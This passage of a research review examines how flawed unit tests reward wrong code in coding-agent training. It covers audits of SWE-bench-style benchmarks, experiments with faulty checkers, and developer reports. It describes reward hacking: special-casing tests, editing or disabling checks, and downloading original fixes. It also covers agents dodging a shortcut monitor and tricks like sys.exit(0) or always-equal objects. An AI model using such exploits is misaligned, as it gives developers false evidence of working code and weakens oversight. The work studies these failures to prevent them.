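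The largest recent study is more favourable to coverage and mutation score, but mainly as ways to compare models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. A suite detected a bug if at least one test passed on the corrected method and failed on the buggy one. Models with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation for mutation score was equally strong. Among suites written by the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2, and the correlation for mutation score was also weak.

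Coverage can therefore help a developer choose a model to write tests, but it does little to identify which of that model's test suites are weak. A developer building a training set has to do both, and the second step determines which tasks will reward wrong programs.

When Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the buggy methods, coverage had only a weak relationship with bug detection, even when they compared models. This was partly because some tests required the buggy behaviour. One buggy method wrongly reported that two pieces of text with the same contents were different if Java stored them as different types. The model that read it wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Used as a training reward, that test would reject a correct program and accept one with the bug.

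### Attacking the tests of SWE-bench Verified

Coding agents usually submit a patch, a set of changes to an existing project. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used language models to look for wrong patches that pass. The November 2026 version covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and works as follows:

1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests that the fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.
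2. The software runs the tests and discards any passing patch whose changed lines match the reference patch.
3. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes.
4. The software runs this script with the reference patch and with each remaining patch. If any result differs, the task counts as one that accepts a wrong patch.

The first attacker was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Its patches passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of those the only passing patches were the reference fix, which it had been told to avoid. The other 11 tasks make up 22.4% of the sample. The June version of the audit counted all 14 (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi still quote 28.5% from that version.

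The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better with the same instructions. The table gives its average over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also rises with more attempts. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each run, but on 35 different tasks across all the runs.

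The last row is the most relevant to training, because a policy normally doesn't see the reference patch. The attacker did see the tests, which many training setups hide, but it wrote only a few patches per task, whereas a policy in training makes many attempts and learns from each result.

Some of the successful patches plainly target the tests. One behaves correctly only when it detects that either of two particular test functions is running. Another returns the fixed text "memoryview" for any binary data of the memoryview type. Others are closer to incomplete fixes, and a different result isn't always wrong. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found a clearly wrong one in 8 tasks (16.3%), while the automatic comparison flagged 11. The sample is also narrow, because it consists of the first tasks in the dataset, which come from two of its 12 projects.

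Newer benchmarks also accept wrong patches. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro for its second version, but Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It did the same for 9 of 112 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. Both figures use a stricter rule, under which a patch counts only if it fails an additional test that the reference solution passes.

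Rajan also used public results for 134 coding systems to check whether agents score higher on weakly tested tasks. Agents solved the 28 weakly tested tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because tasks that are easy to pass with a wrong patch are usually easy to pass with a right one. Sonnet 5.5 could get a patch, right or wrong, past the tests on only 32 tasks, and agents solved those 32 more often by almost the same margin. Combining all three runs left a modest effect beyond what this explains, and it was probably not due to chance.

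### Wrong fixes in training data

An attacker tries to write wrong patches, so its success rate shows what the tests would allow. To find out which patches the tests had rewarded in training, Rajan examined data from SWE-smith, a project that creates repair tasks by adding bugs to working code. Its developers released 5,016 agent runs used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. The model learned by imitating these runs rather than by reinforcement learning, but passing the tests still determined which patches it learned from.

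Rajan took one run per task from 12 projects, left out patches identical to the reference, and compared the behaviour of the remaining 873. Two language models then reviewed the patches whose behaviour differed on an input the issue describes.

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
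| At least one reviewer judged it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |
| The first reviewer judged it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Both reviewers judged it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |

Most of the 169 differences were harmless, such as results in a different order or format. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference did.

The wrong fixes include both exploits and apparent honest mistakes. One patch has a special case for the exact path that the test checks. Another detects the random numbers produced by the test's fixed starting values and returns answers from a table, much like program D. A third, in code that lets users log in through another service, leaves out a check that the connection is encrypted. It passes because, as with B and C, no test covers the missing behaviour. Rajan doesn't report how many of the 60 belong to each group, although the split matters a lot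 for predicting what a policy learns from them.

The same procedure gave a similar result for R2E-Gym, a second public training set. Of 485 patches from five projects, the first reviewer judged 26 to be wrong fixes (5.4%), and the second agreed on 25. In a sample of 384 successful runs from a third set, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 patches were wrong (2.3%). The count rises to 17 (4.4%) if we include eight patches that only one of two models had called wrong.

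Claude models made all of these judgments, and no person labelled any cases. The two reviewers of the SWE-smith patches agreed on whether a patch was wrong in 79% of cases, which is only moderately better than chance given how often each reviewer chose each answer. The 12 projects are not a random sample of SWE-smith's 123. The scripts tested each patch on only a few inputs, so they will have missed some faults.

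The standard of proof matters even more than these limits. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the public rankings for DeepSWE 1.1 and found that 542 of them, or 40%, differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it checked on the same benchmark. The two audits used different runs and different rules, but a gap this large probably comes more from the rules than from the patches. The gap is also a reason for caution about the claim in *Probe to Generate* (2026) that 29.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are "behaviorally incorrect". Rajan describes the study behind that figure more cautiously, as evidence that passing patches often diverge from the reference.

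### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct programs. In February 2026, the company stopped using SWE-bench Verified, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had probably seen its tasks in training. The accompanying audit found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Rajan's summary. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. We can't apply the 59.4% to the other tasks, because rejecting correct solutions makes a task look hard.

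OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

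Many of these tasks have tests that require details that are not in the prompt, so correct solutions fail. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were less common. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4%. Both figures are far below the 23% that Rajan's attacker reached on the second version of the same benchmark. This is understandable because OpenAI's filter started from existing attempts, including records of how they had failed. Those records make it easy to find correct solutions that the tests rejected, but they don't include wrong patches that nobody has written yet.

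The two errors arise because both benchmarks take their tests from the history of real projects, where a developer wrote them to confirm one particular change. OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict about how that change works. *SWE-ABS* (2026) notes that they were not designed to tell alternative solutions apart, so incorrect patches can pass. A single suite can have both problems, for example by requiring an unmentioned function name while leaving half of the requested feature untested. In training, it would give no reward to a complete fix that uses a different name and full reward to an incomplete fix that uses the expected one, so its J could be negative.

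Models can pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% of the tasks in eight months. The higher score is about 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only 531 to be sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed the unstated details, remembered them from its training data, or submitted an incomplete fix that the tests accepted.

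### How the errors are spread across tasks

The SWE-smith audit took only one patch per task, so its 6.9% is consistent with two kinds of dataset. Either about 7% of the passing patches on every task are wrong, or 7% of the tasks accept only wrong patches and the rest have no false positives. If we treat each task separately, Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO predict that the more common correct patches in the first kind of dataset will gradually displace the wrong ones. In the second kind, training would reinforce only wrong patches on the affected tasks.

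Real data probably lies between these two cases. Two of the tasks behind the wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces resemble the second case. Their tests check only unrelated work that the original developer included in the same change, so a patch that does not address the issue at all gets the full reward. Auditors could measure the spread by sampling many passing patches for each task, but they would then have many times more patches to review.

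The programs also change during training, but Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. They cite a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a stronger one. Unit tests may hold up better, since persuasive wording doesn't affect them, but a stronger model also makes subtler mistakes, and Sonnet 5.5 found far more gaps in the same tests than Sonnet 4 did. An audit done before training could therefore underestimate how many of the policy's wrong programs will later pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

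## Training experiments with faulty tests

Audits count the wrong programs that tests accept, but they can't show what a model learns when it is rewarded for writing them. To find out, researchers train models on rewards with known faults and then score the models with a more reliable check. The results seem contradictory, because a reward that was wrong a fifth of the time did almost no damage in some experiments, while one narrow flaw in the checker destroyed the model's ability to do the task in others.

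### Random errors

Rad and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, one program at a time. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the grouping of errors also matters. They trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. During training they reversed some test results, drawing new errors each time a problem recurred. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

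In the main experiment, an error reversed every test result for every program in a group. Clean training raised the model's average score from 0.49 to 0.89, where 1 means that every program passes every test. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. At 40% the score dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. (Later work, including the survey by Gupta and Joshi, quotes a tolerance of 15%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

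Reversing test results for individual programs did more harm than reversing them for whole groups of programs. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the model's best score during training was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when they reversed the results of 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of 10% of individual programs. A second model showed the same pattern. Most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

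The difference makes sense because GRPO compares each program with the rest of its group. If passing programs now fail and failing ones pass, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. With a probability *p* of reversal, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

When errors are confined to 10% of groups, the training signal keeps 80% of its strength and still has the correct direction. Errors in individual programs' rewards, at the same 10% rate, affect many more groups. In a group of eight with one correct program, for example, at least one of the seven wrong programs receives full reward about 52% of the time.

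A real test suite repeats its errors, but neither of these kinds of error is repeatable, and Plesner and colleagues say that their reversals don't model persistent blind spots. They came closer to modeling them when they replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, but only 0.704 with a judge of four billion. The smaller judge's scores also rose while the true ones fell. But they ran each judge only once, and the smaller judge made more mistakes, so the drop could come from the number of errors as well as their kind.

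### Errors that a model can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues planted repeatable errors in the checkers that graded a model's answers. They used sums of long decimal numbers instead of programs, because a computer can check the answers exactly and track what the model learns. One faulty checker accepted every response that contained the word "python", even if the answer was wrong. They trained two open models for 500 steps with each checker, then tested them on 500 new sums.

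| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, correct answers (%) | OLMo3-7B, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

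Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the final scores by a few points. Rejecting a common format had almost no effect, because the models soon learned to avoid it. The repeatable false positives did far more damage, though their effects varied.

When training rewarded the word "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and then worked through the sum much as before. They improved until nearly every response earned the reward, then stalled because the responses within each group no longer differed in reward. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python code for the sum and then make up its output instead of calculating it. Training reinforced this bad habit because it came with the rewarded word.

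Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two measurements on the untrained model. One is how often the trigger appears. The other, which they call *conditional advantage*, is how good the responses containing it tend to be:

C(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over all responses *y* that contain trigger *t*

Here *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that response *y* would get under a perfect checker. Suppose a group has two right answers, with advantages of +1, and two wrong ones, with −1. If the trigger appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

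They tested the idea by training about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four show the main patterns.

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
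| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

If a phrase appears mostly in good answers, both the phrase and good answers become more common during training, and accuracy then stalls. A common phrase that appears mostly in bad answers ruins the model. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A rarer phrase that appears mostly in bad answers tends to disappear as the model improves, before training can reinforce it much.

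The checker also has to reward the trigger often enough for models to exploit it. When it accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy first fell and then partly recovered. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage depends on whether the answers are truly correct and so is the same however often the checker accepts the trigger. A more likely reason is that a trigger accepted half the time earns less reward than doing the arithmetic once the model gets more than half the answers right. This resembles the condition in Li, Pandey and Chen's theory.

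The experiments also show that a checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The effect also depends on the model. A third model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and the faulty checker did not harm it.

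The planted triggers work on every task, unlike most faults in test suites. Program B, with its wrong indices, passes only the tests for the median.

### The faults already in MBPP

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang studied real faults. Zhang *preregistered* the experiment, that is, fixed the main question, the analysis and the threshold for a meaningful effect before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

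Zhang trained pairs of models that differed only in the tests behind the reward. One model in each pair trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other trained on only the tests that EvalPlus had added for the same tasks, about 105 per task. Both used GRPO with groups of eight on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang later repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (one billion). Every model then attempted 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and Zhang used the extra tests to judge which solutions were correct.

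The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The upper bound on the held-out gap, at 95% confidence, is 0.75 points, below Zhang's threshold of 1.5 points. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did not detectably harm the models' abilities.

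Both versions gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.7 on HumanEval, or roughly two points overall. A gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. The experiment therefore rules out a large drop in ability, but the weak tests could still have slowed learning considerably.

### Where the undeserved reward went

Zhang counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Since the extra tests are also sometimes wrong, *disputed* is a clearer term for these programs. They made up 8.8% of everything the main model wrote during training on the original tests, and about 15% of the programs that were rewarded.

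A check run before training predicted which tasks the disputed programs would come from. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of disputed programs among those rewarded during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The check needs no training, but it requires a second, stronger set of tests for each task.

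The disputed programs were therefore concentrated on particular tasks. On tasks where every passing program in the initial sample was disputed, 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed results were also disputed. Only about 15% of those groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, so the rest had no correct program for GRPO to favor.

Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed programs from the main model under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks.

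Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution has a bug that makes it return 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1, and 48 of the 102 extra tests require answers that a correct program doesn't give. Other tests used inputs that the task rules out, or inputs so large that correct but slow programs ran out of time. Zhang's estimate of the share of programs that were wrong started at 68.84% and fell as the audit uncovered more of these cases.

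By this count, about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. That is close to the 6.9% that Rajan's first reviewer found among passing patches in SWE-smith, although the tasks and models are very different. The audit also showed that the extra tests withheld rewards from some correct programs, so the main comparison is between two imperfect rewards. A flawless reward might have done better than either.

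The other two models gave broadly similar results.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the check and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Disputed share of rewards on flagged tasks minus share on other tasks (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Disputed programs that were wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly, so the higher figure in the last row may partly reflect faults in the extra tests that the audit missed.

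### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

The share of disputed programs among the rewarded ones showed no clear rise during training. It should have risen if the models had learned to exploit the original tests. For the main model, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. For DeepSeek-Coder, it fell slightly.

The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 tasks that repeatedly produced disputed programs, sampled new programs from the three untrained models, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks (7 or 10 under other ways of averaging), these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the disputed programs from trained models did. So the tests selected for certain mistakes among the many that the models were already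 making.

The programs also didn't look like exploits, so they were like B and C in the median example rather than D. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 wrong programs differed, whereas a model that had found a trick for passing the tests would probably repeat it. A search for signs of deliberate gaming found none in any of the three models.

These results fit the simple theory in which training leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. They are weaker evidence against the theory's other possibility, that a common wrong program gradually displaces a rarer correct one, because the training was so short. Zhang's totals imply that the models wrote 16 programs per step, enough for two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in a run. A mistake specific to one task therefore had very few chances to take over.

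A follow-up doubled the run length to 800 steps, using the same 250 tasks. The preregistered measure of growth, the share of groups in which every rewarded program was disputed, didn't rise for either model. For DeepSeek-Coder, the experiment would probably have detected a rise of about 3.4 points over the full run. It was less sensitive for Llama, where it would more likely than not have missed a rise of four points.

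Zhang preregistered the held-out comparison, the correlation and the longer runs, but labels the audit of wrong programs and most of the evidence for selection as exploratory, so those results are weaker evidence. Another exploratory result suggests that training on incomplete tests may do harm. On held-out tasks whose original tests were weak, the main model scored 1.60 points higher after training on the extra tests, while on other tasks there was no difference. But five tasks accounted for most of this gap, and the gap was reversed with DeepSeek-Coder.

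We also can't infer much about how a large coding agent would respond to the same pressure from models of one to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Zhang did collect programs from two far stronger models, without training them. About 15% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs that passed the original MBPP tests failed the extra ones, about the same share as for the small model. Faults in the extra tests, which a better programmer can't avoid, probably explain part of this. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the small model's programs, it ranked correct ones above wrong ones about 89% of the time, but it did so only 62% of the time with its own disputed programs. The two sets aren't directly comparable, so the difference may come from the programs rather than from any leniency toward its own work.

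### When the policy can change the check

The models in these experiments could influence the reward only through their answers. A coding agent often works in the same folder as its tests and may be able to edit them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this safely in a small environment built around a number puzzle. The model must combine several given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It submits two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and one with the check, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or disabling the check. A hidden second check compares the solution with the original puzzle and is not used in training.

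Every model had the opportunity to tamper, but only two of the eight trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to do so. The other six got better at the puzzles. One of the two, a model with three billion parameters, eventually tampered on about 60% of problems, usually by changing the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues next trained the six honest models to imitate solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the check, as developers often do. Because the check couldn't detect tampering, about 190 of the 15,599 solutions (1.2%) contained it. The models still almost never tampered after this training, but two of them began to do so within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their tampering rates reached 80% to 90%, and their ability to solve the puzzles collapsed.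 One of them disabled the check in nearly every case, which suggests that it had learned a particular method from the examples. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and stayed honest.

The concentration of bad examples mattered more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B tampered on fewer than 20% of problems after seeing about 190 bad examples among 15,599, but on about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with tampering in 10% of the examples and also found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning quickly learned to exploit the check.

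EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to get models to exploit faulty tests. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of weakness in the checks, and the task descriptions included hints from which a model could in principle work out each weakness. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between scores on the weak check and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

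A second experiment suggests that ability wasn't the main obstacle. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits about 25% of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. The group suspects that a low tendency to use exploits unprompted also explains the slow learning in its earlier experiments.

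### Does exploitability explain the differences?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Exploitable false positives, which they define as those the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce, make the policy stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

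This explains the contrast between random reversals and trigger words well. A model can learn to write "python", but it can't learn to cause a random error, because nothing it writes makes the error more likely. The error rate still matters within each type of error, as Plesner and colleagues found when they reversed 40% of groups. But it can't explain why accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, while accepting answers that contained one word lowered it by 85.

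Zhang's result on MBPP doesn't meet Gupta and Joshi's own definition of errors that the policy can't exploit, although they classify it that way. The models wrote disputed programs from the first steps, and on some tasks almost every reward went to such a program, so the models clearly produced these programs often enough for training to reinforce them.

The programs had no common behaviour that triggered the reward. A wrong index earns a reward on the median task but usually fails elsewhere, so the updates from different tasks don't all push the model toward the same behaviour. "Python" and a disabled check earn a reward on every task, and each success makes the next one more likely. A better explanation is therefore that a false positive is dangerous when the same behaviour produces it across many tasks. By this standard, D is more dangerous than B or C.

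Honest mistakes could also share a behaviour. If most test suites in a training set left out empty lists, for example, a policy that stopped handling them would lose no reward, and its programs would be shorter and easier to get right, though no single program would look like an exploit. Zhang's experiment found no clear sign of such a habit on held-out tasks, which would have revealed a strong one, at least for cases that the extra tests cover. But such a habit might take more than 400 steps to develop.

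The tampering experiments also show that exploitability depends on both the model and the check, and can change before reinforcement learning begins. All eight models in *Countdown-Code* faced the same flawed check, and two learned to exploit it. A few bad examples then changed the outcome for two of the others. GPT-OSS and Qwen found new exploits equally often when asked, but differed greatly in how often they used them unasked.

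This makes the explanation easier to apply after training than before. Both measurements that worked in advance, conditional advantage and Zhang's 16 samples per task, require the untrained model to already show the behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues' prepared models almost never tampered at first, so 16 samples per task would probably have contained no tampering to measure.

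## Reports from developers' own training runs

Most of the training experiments above used small models, and in many of them researchers had planted the faults. Companies that train large coding agents face faults nobody planted, and their agents can run commands, read files and sometimes use the internet. Alibaba's Qwen team and Anthropic have both described what their agents learned under these conditions.

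### Thin tests and copied answers

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team describes training on tasks built from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. For each task, the team's software separates an accepted change into the fix and the tests that came with it, then restores the project to its state before the change. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. An agent gets the reward if its patch passes the tests.

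This procedure doesn't ensure that the tests match the written task. In one example, the whole task description is "Code to delete a dataset", and the test requires a message with a spelling mistake. In another, the issue is an import that fails when an optional package is missing, but the tests check unrelated calculations in plasma physics.

The team distinguishes ordinary false positives, which occur because the tests leave something out, from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a leak, for instance by downloading the original fix. It calls hacking a special case of false positives. But a downloaded fix is normally correct, so it isn't a false positive by the definition used for the median programs. The harm is that training has rewarded the agent for finding the answer instead of writing it.

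To deal with poor tests, the team built a filter in which an AI judge explores each project, runs commands, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Against human labels, the judge's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.7% for clarity but 81.2% for the match between tests and instructions. Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

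The filter may have reduced false negatives more than false positives. Poor tasks were most common among those that an internal model never solved. Training on such tasks wastes computing time, but it can't reward a mistake because no patch passes.

### Which shortcuts went with success

The team also had an automated reviewer search training rollouts for seven behaviours that could let an agent pass without properly solving the task.

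| Behaviour | Share of rollouts (%) | Share of these that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Basing the patch on how the grader probably works | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Changing the test setup | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32 | 72.34 |
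| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| All rollouts | 100 | 59.99 |

Of the shortcuts, only retrieving the solution was clearly associated with success. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The team suggests that these precautions made several of the other shortcuts less effective.

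Rollouts that fitted code to the visible tests appear to have passed less often than the rest, which must have passed about 63.6% of the time. This may be because agents do it mainly on tasks they are already struggling with. GRPO compares rollouts only within a task, so a patch fitted to the tests can still earn a large advantage where every attempt without such fitting fails. This may have happened often, because a quarter of all passing rollouts (about 15.5% of all rollouts) fitted code to the tests.

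The reviewer's categories are broad, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the rewards went to wrong programs. In one example of fitting code to tests, an agent working on a date library noticed that the tests used the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so it planned its code around those defaults. That could be overfitting or a reasonable guess about what the developers wanted. In the example of changing the tests, an agent added a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers routinely do.

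### Monitoring how agents reach a solution

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen team added a monitor that checks each agent's commands, network access and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When it finds a match, the software penalizes the agent's tokens. At regular intervals, another AI agent reviews recent rollouts and adds new tricks to the list. In an earlier project, when the team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands, according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

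The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor flagged the rollout | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed without being flagged ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen it. During its training, the pass rate could keep rising while the clean rate fell sharply near the end. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, rewards also rose while correctness fell.

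The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits the improvement to the quality judge and the monitor together, but this comparison varied only the monitor. The 20-point rise in the clean rate overstates how much better the model became at programming. The team counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly, and the monitor flagged 38% of the unmonitored model's rollouts. The team also used the same monitor for training and for measuring the result, so an agent that had learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor would count as clean.

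A clean pass can also come from an incorrect program. If an agent wrote program B without looking anything up, its code would pass the tests and the monitor would find nothing suspicious. The team doesn't report how many clean passes were incorrect in this way.

### Special cases for particular tests

In February 2025, Anthropic released a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, the model, when working as an agent, sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the test to match its output. It usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and often labelled the code with a comment such as "special case for test XYZ".

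Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. The company changed its training, which it says greatly reduced the behaviour, and advised developers to prompt for general solutions and watch for unexpected changes to test files. The card gives no rates from before or after the changes. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that a model had learned during a coding run to pass tests without solving the tasks.

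Later cards include hacking rates on coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of these problems, or 20.0% when prompted not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often and responded less to the instruction, with rates of 45.0% and 37.5%.

These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary work, because the model had no legitimate way to succeed. They also can't measure natural false positives, since an honest attempt at an impossible problem fails.

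Anthropic has since released several newer models but doesn't regard the problem as solved. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

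*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is an Anthropic study of whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. The researchers first continued pretraining a model on ordinary text mixed with 1% synthetic documents, such as invented papers and blog posts, that described ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

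One trick ends the program with `sys.exit(0)`, and the testing software treats the exit code 0 as success. Another returns an object that compares as equal to anything. A median function that returned such an object would pass all three tests in the earlier example. The same object works on any task whose tests use ordinary equality checks, whereas program D needs a new table for each task.

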